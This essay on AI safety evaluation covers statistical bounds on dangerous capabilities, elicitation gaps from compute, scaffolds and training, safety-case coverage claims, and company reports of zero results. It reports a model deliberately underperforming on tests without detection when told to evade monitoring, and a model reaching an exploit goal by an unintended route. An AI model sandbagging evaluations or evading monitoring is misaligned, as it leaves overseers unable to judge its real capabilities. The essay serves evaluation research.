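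Many real attacks are closer to the second case. An intruder who has a working password still has it after the next step fails, unless someone notices and changes it. Defenders who detect failures and remove intruders therefore stop the current attempt and also make the intruder start again, which makes the same test results much more reassuring. Campaigns with many attempts are also affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for solving Zero Energy was $168, according to Constantin, so a thousand runs at that price would cost $168,000.

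All these certificates rely on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that at every point in a real campaign, whatever has happened before, the model's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than in the test. The tests don't check this. The assumption fails if the model learns from its mistakes, or if it reaches a state from which the next step is easier than from the state prepared for the test. The calculation also requires that there be no other route to the goal, but Højmark and colleagues found that models often take one.

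A shared cause can also break the assumption. Suppose that in 8.8% of campaigns the model's tools suit the target and every step succeeds, while in the rest every step fails. The model would still have a 2.5% chance of failing all forty separately prepared tests. But its chance of completing the task in four attempts would be 8.8%, rather than one in 16,600, because all four steps succeed whenever the tools suit the target. Multiplying the small probabilities is valid only if success at one milestone doesn't raise the chance of success at the next above the level inferred from the tests.

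### Do correlated skills leave less warning?

Governments would have time to respond if AI showed that it could cause limited harm before it could cause a catastrophe, as some people expect. Such a warning requires the lesser ability to arrive first and someone to notice it. Tight correlation between abilities seems to make this less likely, which would mean that people who believe most strongly in a general factor should expect the fewest warnings. If malware writing, evading detection and acquiring money all improve together, a model that has one of these skills may already have the others, and nobody will have seen any of them in isolation.

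A rough calculation supports part of the argument. Suppose general ability rises by 1 unit a year and a catastrophe needs four equally difficult skills. The task-specific part of each skill makes it arrive somewhat early or late. The average time between the first skill arriving and the last is about 2.06 times the standard deviation of that task-specific part, which gives 11 months of warning at a correlation of 0.79 and 18 months at 0.48.

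But perfectly correlated skills arrive together only if they are equally difficult. If sabotaging a power grid is much harder than stealing a password, models will learn to steal passwords first, however strong the correlation. A strong correlation then makes the easier skill a more reliable warning of the harder one, because the order in which they arrive and the time between them are more predictable. Suppose the easier skill's threshold is 1 unit lower, so it should arrive a year earlier. The harder skill would still arrive first about 6% of the time at a correlation of 0.79, and 16% of the time at 0.48.

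The case for preferring strong correlation is also better when any one skill is enough to cause the harm. With four equally difficult alternatives, the danger begins when an AI acquires the first. That happens about six months before the average skill arrives at a correlation of 0.79, and about nine months before at 0.48. Weak correlation therefore brings the danger forward, and the other three skills arrive too late to serve as a warning. If the harm needs all four skills, weak correlation delays the danger and lengthens the warning.

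*On Jaggedness* argues that an AI's worst performance is a lagging indicator, because by the time its weakest abilities match a human's, its average and best abilities will be far ahead. This is right for harms with many alternative routes, but when a model must complete a chain of steps alone, the weakest necessary step is the one to watch.

Recent hacking results show that success on an easier test can come before success on a harder one, yet give little advance warning. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network. Less than eight months later, it reported that two other models had broken into Zero Energy, a harder range. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

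## When failure on a test is not inability

A statistical bound based on failed tasks assumes that the model could not have done them. But models also fail because the instructions were unclear, a tool was missing or the test ended too soon. These failures make models look less capable than they are, and testing more tasks doesn't close this elicitation gap.

### Where the gap comes from

A model that fails to break into a server might have succeeded with a prompt telling it to check which programs the server was running, a scaffold that let it keep notes, ten times as much computing time, or further training on a few hundred solved break-ins. A model could also do badly on purpose, which would lower its scores by an unknown amount.

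*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts such improvements into five types: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating better training data. Because different improvements help on different tasks, the paper converts each one into a "compute-equivalent gain", the extra training compute that would raise performance by the same amount.

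METR (2024) ran agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. Before OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions, it succeeded on 5% of them. OpenAI's later training raised this by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. These additions raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

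METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. But it still expected substantial room for improvement, partly because it could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service. Its agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so more computing time did not seem to matter much, though the best models now keep improving past that point.

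### Why more tasks don't help

An evaluator who wants an upper limit on a model's success rate has to allow for both chance and poor elicitation:

upper bound = estimate + sampling margin + elicitation allowance

The estimate is the model's success rate on the test. The sampling margin accounts for chance in which tasks the evaluator drew, and the elicitation allowance accounts for how much better the model might do on the same tasks with better elicitation.

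Suppose a model solves 20% of a random sample of tasks, and the evaluator thinks better elicitation could add up to 15 percentage points. With the usual 95% margin, the bound is:

| Tasks | Estimate | Sampling margin | Elicitation allowance | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 7.8 | 15 | 42.8% |
| 400 | 20% | 3.9 | 15 | 38.9% |
| 1,600 | 20% | 2.0 | 15 | 37.0% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 0 | 15 | 35.0% |

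Quadrupling the suite from 100 tasks to 400 halves the sampling margin but does not change the elicitation allowance. If the danger threshold is 35%, an evaluator who ignored elicitation would think 28 tasks were enough to show that the model is below it, but no number of tasks is enough once the allowance is included.

Suppose a model fails every task it is given, on a test that brings out only a fraction *e* of the successes that good elicitation would. If the model could do a share *p* of the tasks with good elicitation, it fails a randomly chosen one on this test with probability 1 − *ep*. If it fails all 299 of 299 random tasks, we can say with 95% confidence that *ep* is below 1%, so *p* is below 1%/*e*. This bound is 2% if the test brings out half of the possible successes and 10% if it brings out a tenth. If every task needs a tool that the model didn't have, *e* is zero and the failures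 put no bound on *p*.

More tasks do help in this case, provided the evaluator knows that *e* is above some minimum. Doubling the number of tasks makes up for halving *e*. But the evaluator has to find that minimum separately, for example by trying the same set-up on a model known to have the ability.

Comparing a new model with an old one doesn't remove the problem either, because the elicitation gap cancels out only if it is the same size for both models, and there is now good evidence that it often isn't.

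### Giving models more computing time

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much scores depend on the computing budget. AISI's researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger budgets than evaluators normally use. When an attempt grew too long for a model to process at once, the software replaced the earlier parts with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any of them was correct. In half of the attempts, the software told the model whether each answer was right.

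The table gives the average gain in percentage points, or in the benchmark's own points for HealthBench. The last column is a calculation from these results, and assumes that each tenfold increase in the budget adds the same amount:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
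| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the budget rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks vary a lot, and the table starts from the top of the range. An evaluator who used the bottom of the range, about 0.9 million tokens for TerminalBench, would probably miss more.

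The FrontierMath result is rough, since the test had only 12 problems and the gain amounts to one or two of them.

McFadyen and colleagues used earlier AISI data on 71 hacking challenges with a limit of 50 million tokens, a hundred times METR's limit in 2024. The scores of all ten models tested were still rising at the limit. Five models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated network with a limit of 100 million tokens, and the scores of three were still rising at that limit. These scores are lower bounds on the models' abilities, and the data don't show how much higher the scores would go with more tokens.

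A model's score can stop rising with longer attempts before it reaches the best the model can do. Longer attempts barely improved HealthBench scores, but when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget into ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the share of conversations scoring above a fixed threshold rose from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, the same change raised the success rate only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and lowered it for three of the newer models.

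Scoring a model by the best of its many answers suits some dangers better than others. A hacker can usually tell at once whether an attack worked, so one success in hundreds of tries may be enough. Someone growing a virus can't check each version of a protocol as quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't. The lower figure is probably the better guide for tasks that are slow to check.

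Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. A developer who compares a new model with an old one on a small budget may therefore miss much of the difference between them.

### Changing the scaffold

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use. In ReAct, the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out. The third divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress.

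Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with the ReAct scaffold and 84% with the scaffold that uses a planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude attempts that failed because of a software fault at Anthropic's end. Counting those attempts as wrong answers reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. On the same questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 6 for GPT-5.5. The fault did not affect either of these models.

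ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser in place of a search tool and no text editor. That makes it hard to say why Opus did better, but it matters less for a safety evaluation. A user can change the tools as easily as the scaffold, so both belong in the elicitation gap. A bigger limitation is that Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, and the gaps might be larger or smaller with it on.

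Picking the best and worst of three noisy scores also exaggerates the gap somewhat, since the difference can never be negative. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the result for Opus, because the interval for the gain over ReAct was well above zero.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, with the software faults excluded, the elicitation gap shrank from 25 points for Anthropic's smallest model to 3 for its largest. On the harder questions, it was 26, 22 and 28 points for the small, medium and large models. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the gap will disappear as models improve. Testing with even one alternative scaffold would show whether a model's score is fragile, and Starace recommends this as an inexpensive check.

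These gaps look much larger than the 8 points METR gained in 2024, but METR started from a scaffold that already worked fairly well. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a careless evaluator could have found a larger gap in 2024 too.

Small losses from several test settings can combine into a large one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of 18,574 academic papers that tested language models, gives the example of nine settings that each preserve 95% of a model's performance. If the losses are independent, the model keeps only 63% (0.95⁹). In practice the losses overlap, because extra computing time can partly make up for a poor scaffold, so an evaluator can't simply multiply or add losses measured separately.

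The audit also shows that published failures are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% of the full texts stated whether that mode was on.

### When uneven gains change the correlations

If a larger budget adds 12 points to every model's mathematics score and nothing to its medical score, the correlation between the two benchmarks doesn't change. An evaluator would need to allow for a larger gain in mathematics than in medicine, but could predict one score from the other just as well.

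Poor elicitation can inflate the correlations between benchmarks. If a leaderboard tests some models with extended reasoning and others without it, the first group will probably do better on most benchmarks, which makes the general factor look stronger than it is.

Correlations look weaker than they are when the gap between score and ability depends on the combination of model and task. On the easier questions in Starace's study, Gemini scored 84% with a scaffold that planned everything first, within 6 points of its best. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 23% with the same scaffold, 23 points below its best. If a suite uses different scaffolds for different tasks, models' abilities will seem uneven partly because some scaffolds suit some models better than others.

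Suppose scores on any two tasks correlate at 0.8 when models are well elicited. If uneven elicitation adds model-by-task variance equal to 60% of the original total, the correlation falls to 0.8 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.5. An evaluator who sees only the 0.5 would conclude that the abilities themselves are weakly related.

### Training every model before the test

The largest source of uneven elicitation may be training. Developers often know what kinds of questions benchmarks contain, and some prepare their models for those questions more than others do. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating, in which a model trains on the actual test questions. A student who practises with past exam papers hasn't cheated, but may score higher than an equally able student who has never seen the format.

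Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose training every model on the same relevant data before testing it. When they did this, many apparent cases of "emergence", in which an ability seems to appear suddenly in larger models, largely vanished. Some sudden jumps in test scores may therefore come from differences in preparation, which matters to anyone who treats such a jump as a warning.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks of language understanding, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. They trained each model separately for each benchmark on up to 50,000 examples, producing 1,464 trained models. They then compared the model rankings across benchmarks, both before and after this training.

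They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 before the training to 0.76 after it, and agreement improved for 274 of 276 benchmark pairs. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks typically agreed on which of two models was better 76% of the time before the training and 88% after it. After the training, benchmarks on different subjects, such as question answering and mathematics, agreed on average nearly as much as benchmarks on the same subject.

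The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%. If all the benchmarks correlated equally, the correlation between any two would have risen from about 0.69 to 0.85, and the task-specific share of the variance would have fallen by about half. If prediction errors also follow a bell curve, a model predicted from the other benchmarks to score one standard deviation below a threshold on an untested benchmark would have a 0.4% chance of actually being over the threshold, down from 3.7%.

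The sample mixes tiny old models with newer ones of up to 14 billion parameters, which inflates both correlations. But both comparisons use the same 61 models, so the mixture alone doesn't explain the increase. Within Alibaba's Qwen family, the first component's share rose even more, from 74% to 93%.

Zhang and colleagues may still overstate how much of the disagreement comes from preparation. They left out six benchmarks on which the training had gone wrong, for instance because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. Some of the weakest models may also have scored close to chance on some benchmarks before the training. Their ranking would then have been mostly noise, and training that lifted them above chance would improve agreement even if their developers had all prepared them equally.

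### Doing it with one labelled example

Training every model for every test requires suitable examples, which are scarce for dangerous tasks. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, reduced the requirement to a single question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question to learn the kind of response the test requires. It then practises on the test's own questions without seeing the answers. For each question, it produces 32 responses, and the training rewards the most common answer.

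This raised the correlation between two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, from 0.58 to 0.91. To check that models weren't just getting used to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of another benchmark and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same.

They also compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. Those versions led by an average of 27 points in published results, but the lead almost vanished after every model had the same preparation. An evaluator who had tested only the original model would have badly underestimated how well it could perform after a little training.

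The method also worked in a less familiar domain, diagnosing patients from their records. One small medical model improved from 69% to 86%. But some models needed the single labelled example. Without it, one learned to answer "appendicitis" for 99.93% of patients, because giving the same answer every time guarantees a majority.

The correlations between AI abilities therefore look weak partly because models are unevenly prepared for different tasks. A model that is strong in general but poor at one kind of task may only need some practice. If anyone can download and train the model, its general score may be a better guide to what it could soon do than its low score on that task. This makes prediction easier, but it also means an isolated weakness is not very reassuring.

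### Long tasks

It is much less clear that preparation explains uneven results on long tasks such as cyberattacks. Zhang and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice questions. Wang and Heckel say their method doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs may look completely different, so a majority vote can't identify the right one. They haven't tried it on tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

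METR's result for GPT-4 shows that preparation can greatly affect how well agents perform, but it compares an almost unprepared model with a competently trained one. Developers now train leading models extensively to use tools and write code, so the remaining difference may be between the kinds of long task models practise and the kinds they don't. Software-fixing models do poorly on CyberGym, which fits this pattern, although nobody has shown that training on security tasks would bring them level with other models.

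Uneven preparation could matter more on longer tasks. If practice raises a model's success at each step from 90% to 95%, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all 20 steps of a task rises from 12% to 36%. Two models of similar underlying ability could then get very different scores because one had practised that kind of task.

But a long task may also need skills that brief practice doesn't supply, such as noticing a mistake made hours earlier. If so, the uneven scores would reflect real differences in ability and would remain after training. Researchers could test this by training several open models on the same varied set of long tasks and checking whether the models' rankings then agree more closely across new tasks. Until someone does this, the increase from 0.69 to 0.85 is evidence only about short questions.

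A cautious evaluator can still use the idea to set an allowance. Developers have drawn out more of a model's ability on tasks they train it for heavily, such as programming problems with automatic checks. The evaluator could assume that, with enough effort, the model would do as well on a dangerous task as it does on heavily trained tasks that take people the same amount of time. This may overestimate the danger when the task depends on knowledge the model lacks.

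### Drawing out an ability or creating one

An elicitation allowance makes sense only if there is a limit to what counts as elicitation. With enough data and computing power, someone could train almost any model to do almost anything AI can do, so a bound that allowed for unlimited training would no longer describe the model the evaluator tested.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line at what they call accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a limited budget. Training that makes those behaviours more likely is elicitation. Training that adds behaviours to the set is creation. They divide a model's possible behaviours into four groups:

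- **Reliable:** the model already does it in ordinary use, and training makes it steadier.
- **Rare:** the model does it occasionally, so it shows up in a large number of attempts.
- **Behind a barrier:** the model would have to get through a series of unlikely steps, and needs help from search, tools or feedback along the way.
- **Out of reach:** the model has no chance of doing it without new information or a different kind of training.

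Rare behaviours are the most awkward for evaluators. In a common form of training, which rewards good responses while keeping the model close to its original behaviour, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a model finds a working attack once in 1,000 attempts. If a successful attack earns 6.9β more reward than a failure, training multiplies the odds by about 1,000, and the model then succeeds about half the time. But if the old probability is zero, the new one is zero too, however large the reward.

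An evaluator who ran the original model ten times would have had a 1% chance of seeing the attack. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would have required about 3,000 runs. Someone who trained the model further could therefore make the attack reliable without teaching the model anything new, even though the ten-run test would almost certainly have missed it.

Li and Liu propose a way to classify improvements, not an experiment, and they accept that there is no single way to measure accessible support. What counts as accessible also depends on the budget. An attack that succeeds once in a million attempts is out of reach for a hobbyist but perhaps only rare for a government.

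However, their distinction helps in interpreting the training experiments. Zhang and colleagues gave models up to 50,000 examples per benchmark, which may have taught them some new material. But how well the base models predicted ordinary text before this training was already a good guide to their later ranking (an average τ of 0.78), which suggests that they already had much of the ability. Wang and Heckel gave each model one answer and otherwise relied on the model's own responses. This added very little new information, so their gains are stronger evidence of abilities that the models already had.

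One kind of extra training in that study, imitating solutions from the much stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept its advantage after every model had been prepared in the same way. This is closer to creating an ability, because the solutions contained information that the smaller model didn't have.

In practice, a safety case should state what resources its bound allows for, because evaluators can't test a claim that no amount of further training would make the model pass a danger threshold. A developer might instead claim that nobody could make it pass with less than $100,000 of computing time and 1,000 expert demonstrations. Evaluators can test that claim by using the same resources themselves. The bound then needs a margin only for the possibility that someone else would use them more effectively.

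The right resources depend on who can change the model. If the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on its own servers, outsiders can vary prompts, tools and computing time but can train the model only as far as the developer permits. If the weights are public or stolen, anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can train the model further. METR's example evaluation protocol adds a safety margin partly for this reason. The margin for a downloadable model also has to cover methods not yet invented, because the developer can't recall the copies when a better method appears.

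## Coverage claims in safety cases and company practice

A developer who argues that a model is too weak to cause serious harm has to show that the model scores low on the tests and that the tested tasks represent every serious way the harm could come about. Testing more tasks only partly supports the second claim.

### An inability argument step by step

Researchers from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, wrote out a model inability argument for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024). They start from the claim that a model would pose no unacceptable cyber risk if released, then break it into narrower claims until evaluators can support each one with evidence, such as a test result or an expert's opinion. Most steps also need a side-claim, for instance that a list of possible attacks is complete. The template includes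 "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

| Step | Coverage claim | Would testing more tasks support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The developer will notice and stop any new kind of attack in time | No |
| Risk models | The listed scenarios include the easiest ways to cause serious harm | No |
| Required capabilities | Nobody can carry out a scenario without the capabilities listed for it | No |
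| Proxy tasks | A model that fails the test tasks would fail at the real ones | Partly, if the new tasks are more varied or realistic |
| Thresholds | A score below the threshold is too low to help an attacker | Partly, but people have to attempt the tasks too |
| Results | The score reflects the best the model can do | It reduces sampling error but not the elicitation gap |

At the top level of their safety case, Goemans and colleagues divide attacks into conventional and novel ones, which together cover every attack. But nobody can list novel attacks in advance. For these, the argument relies on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case and a procedure for taking the model offline quickly, none of which is evidence that the model lacks the capability. The defeaters are also serious, since harm could spread faster than the developer responds, and a company has strong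 incentives not to withdraw its product.

For conventional attacks, the evaluator lists risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technically skilled non-expert who uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Even five attackers, six methods and four targets would make 120 combinations. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest testing at least the "easiest" risk models, which demand the least skill, and inferring that an AI model too weak for those is too weak for the rest.

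This shortcut saves a lot of work, but it assumes that scenarios that are easy for people are also easy for models. That assumption holds on average over a wide range of difficulty but fails for many individual tasks. Public research also cannot cover every attack method, because governments keep some secret, so Goemans and colleagues recommend working with national cybersecurity authorities.

Next, the evaluator works out which capabilities a scenario requires and chooses proxy tasks for them. The template uses two suites of capture-the-flag puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. A bigger suite would measure skill at these puzzles more precisely, but it takes experiments or expert judgment to determine whether that skill represents the ability to attack a power company. Goemans and colleagues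 warn that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly on, and that abilities may combine in ways that separate scores don't reveal.

A threshold turns the score into a claim about attackers. In the template's example, the model must not raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". To find the score that matches this level, evaluators would ideally give the same puzzles to non-experts and apprentices who have only internet search to help them. Even then, study volunteers may not try as hard as real criminals.

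Finally, the evaluator has to show that the results reflect what the model can do. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that the models of the day could deliberately underperform on a test. That assumption no longer looks safe. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model could underperform without detection when testers told it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that the model tends to underperform without such instructions.

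Goemans and colleagues leave open how many evaluation set-ups are enough, and call handling this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. They also note that their template treats every claim as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities. Suppose a developer is 95% sure of each of the six claims in the table. If the doubts are unrelated, the probability that all six claims are true is only 74%. Removing all doubt about one claim, for example through unlimited testing, would raise this to 77%. If any claim is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe.

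### Correlated with the danger, or necessary for it

At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what has to be true before a failed test can count as evidence of safety:

- Evaluators have considered every relevant threat, including any that the AI might discover and they did not.
- A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous task.
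- Evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

Goemans and colleagues describe a proxy as a task on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart are stricter and require success on the proxy to be necessary for success at the dangerous task, which a correlation cannot establish.

Suppose proxy scores correlate with the dangerous ability at 0.9 across models, which is higher than the correlation between most pairs of benchmarks, and the danger threshold is at the average level of that ability. If scores follow bell curves, a model one standard deviation below average on the proxy has about a 2% chance of being over the threshold. The chance would be zero if the dangerous ability required the proxy skill and the model lacked that skill.

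A proxy stops being necessary once there is another way to reach the goal. GPT-6 Astra found another way during ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra received a description of one flaw and failed to build an attack from it, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to run its own code on the target. An evaluator who scored only the intended method would have recorded a failure, even though the model had taken control of the program.

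Barnett and Thiergart argue that an AI acting on its own may exploit weaknesses in "inhuman ways" that don't require competence at the proxy tasks, and that nobody knows how to justify using a proxy given this possibility.

They are more optimistic about misuse by people, where evaluators need to understand the threats only as well as the attackers do. That is demanding when the attacker is a government, but at least possible. For an autonomous AI, evaluators would need to anticipate whatever the AI might notice. A list of scenarios that is adequate for one kind of safety case may therefore be inadequate for the other, even if the model and test results are the same.

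Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. A developer who plans to stop when a model shows a "precursor" ability assumes that the precursor will appear before the dangerous ability, and early enough for someone to detect it. Barnett and Thiergart note that the two abilities could arrive together if they depend on the same underlying factor. A strong general factor is therefore a problem for this plan unless the precursor ability is clearly easier than the dangerous one.

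They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify all these assumptions, subject to outside review, and that regulators halt development when the justification is inadequate. Since they also believe that several of the assumptions cannot be justified today, the rule would stop much current work, a consequence they accept. A regulator who finds this too severe would need to decide how much doubt to tolerate, and probabilities would help with that.

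### What margins and experts can repair

Goemans and colleagues suggest setting conservative thresholds because evaluators may have missed some of a model's ability. For instance, if an apprentice scores 40% on the puzzles, the developer could set the model's limit at 20%. This protects against underestimating the model's ability by a modest amount, whether because a somewhat better scaffold would raise its score or because the suite happens to be harder than the real task.

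A lower threshold gives much less protection when the evaluation omits a route to the harm. Suppose one in ten of the models able to cause the harm lack the proxy skill. No number of failed proxy tasks can then reduce the odds that a model is dangerous by more than a factor of ten. An evaluator who began at even odds would still have to put the probability of danger at 9% or more.

Expert review can find routes that an evaluation missed. Specialists know how past attacks worked, and outside reviewers have less reason than the developer to choose convenient tasks. Reviewers judge misuse best, because they can imagine themselves as the human attacker, and are least reliable on attacks unlike anything people have done. Adding more reviewers helps little if they all learned from the same historical cases.

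The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is to test an easier ability that the harm requires. A model that can't reliably operate a computer won't run a long cyberattack alone, whatever strategy it invents. This kind of argument needs few assumptions about the attacker's plan and, as with any bottleneck, doesn't depend on how the other abilities correlate. But models learn easy tasks first. Once a model passes them, the argument no longer holds, and the developer has to use a harder task that is less obviously necessary.

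### METR's one-hour bound

METR tried this approach in 2024 with an example protocol for testing models that might cause harm on their own. Its aim was to "meaningfully bound" the risk of catastrophe at a practical price, with a small team, a few million dollars and about a month. The protocol grouped tasks into seven levels by the time a person would need:

| Level | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|
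| 0 | 1–4 minutes | Answer a very quick research question |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | Write a simple program |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | Fix problems on a server |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | Make a plausible phishing site and email |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | Replicate a machine-learning paper |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | Find duplicate transactions in messy payment data |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | Write a worm that turns a network into a botnet |

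To score a model, the evaluator averages its success rates within each level and adds the seven averages to get a total, *L*. The model's horizon is 4ᴸ minutes. A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and 0% on the last two, has *L* = 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

METR considered a time horizon below one hour a very conservative bound. It judged that a model below this bound was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer released it or trained an improved version with four times as much effective computing power.

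One hour corresponds to a total of about 2.95, and very different models could fall just under that bound. One might succeed at almost all tasks of up to an hour and at none that are longer. Another might succeed 42% of the time at every level, including tasks that take a person a month, and would be far more alarming.

METR anticipated this problem and told evaluators to check that success rates approached 100% on easier tasks and that a few tasks didn't dominate the score. In one of METR's examples, a model has a time horizon of 2.8 hours, with success rates of 70% on tasks of several minutes and 20% on month-long tasks. METR told evaluators to assume that a score with this profile was misleading. It also required someone to read the transcripts of failed runs to find out whether the task, the scoring or the software was at fault.

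These checks can detect an odd profile on the tasks in the suite, but not an ability that the suite leaves out. METR acknowledged that its tests would miss a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but poor with computers, or one that knew nothing about software engineering but excelled at everything else. It accepted this gap because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be fairly general. The bound therefore relied on abilities being correlated, at least among tasks done on a computer.

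It relied much less on the number of tasks. The top two levels had only one or two tasks each, so a single month-long task could change the horizon by up to a factor of four. METR also saw little point in raising the confidence level from 95% to 99%, since most of the uncertainty was about whether the threshold was in the right place. The one-hour figure was a judgment about the world that no amount of testing could have confirmed.

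METR now measures models by their 50% time horizon, which it calculates by fitting a curve to all the results rather than summing levels. The one-hour bound can't rule out dangerous capabilities in today's leading models, because they complete almost all of METR's larger, newer suite. Their developers have to argue that the models lack a more specific capability, or rely on safeguards.

### What reported zeros are based on

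Company reports often give little information about how many tasks a negative result covers. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looked for reported results of zero or close to it from eight developers, choosing the earliest suitable document from each. Three of the chosen results came with a count. The last column below applies the bound for a record of no successes, as if the tasks were a random sample of similar ones:

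| Model | Reported result | Upper bound on the share of similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 0 of 10 runs of one task | 95% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 reverse-engineering challenges, with 30 attempts each | 53% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 hacking challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts each | 21% |

The repeated attempts hardly affect these bounds. Even a random sample of this size would not have ruled out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve half of all comparable problems.

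The claims that Singh selected from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft did not include the number of tasks. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects for a small model. Singh found no suitable document from Mistral. All the selected documents date from 2025, and each result was part of a larger set of evidence. The audit can't show how often companies report zeros or whether they gave the missing counts elsewhere, but it does show that "zero" can refer to runs, tasks or an unstated quantity, which support very different conclusions.

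### OpenAI's reports in 2026

OpenAI no longer argues that its models are incapable of hacking at the level it calls Critical, its highest level of concern. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. By September 2026 it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

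The evidence came from far more tasks than the zero scores from 2025 did. ExploitBench has 41 known flaws in one piece of browser software, with five attempts at each, and Astra received the maximum score. Another benchmark has 183 flaws in similar software. OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of the older flaws, so it built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra also did well on that version, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

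Claiming that a model has a capability requires much less coverage than claiming that it lacks one. Astra's failure on every challenge in the hardest category of Irregular's outside tests therefore doesn't undermine OpenAI's conclusion.

Biology is different, because there OpenAI still relies on low scores at the Critical level. It gave Astra four tests of biological prediction and set an "indicative threshold" for each:

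| What the model has to predict | Data | Threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a harmless virus's shell assemble properly | 1,100 sequences | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | About half of 411 mutations | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells | 3 viruses and 35 proteins | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus of bacteria and its host evolve | 30 days of sequencing | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

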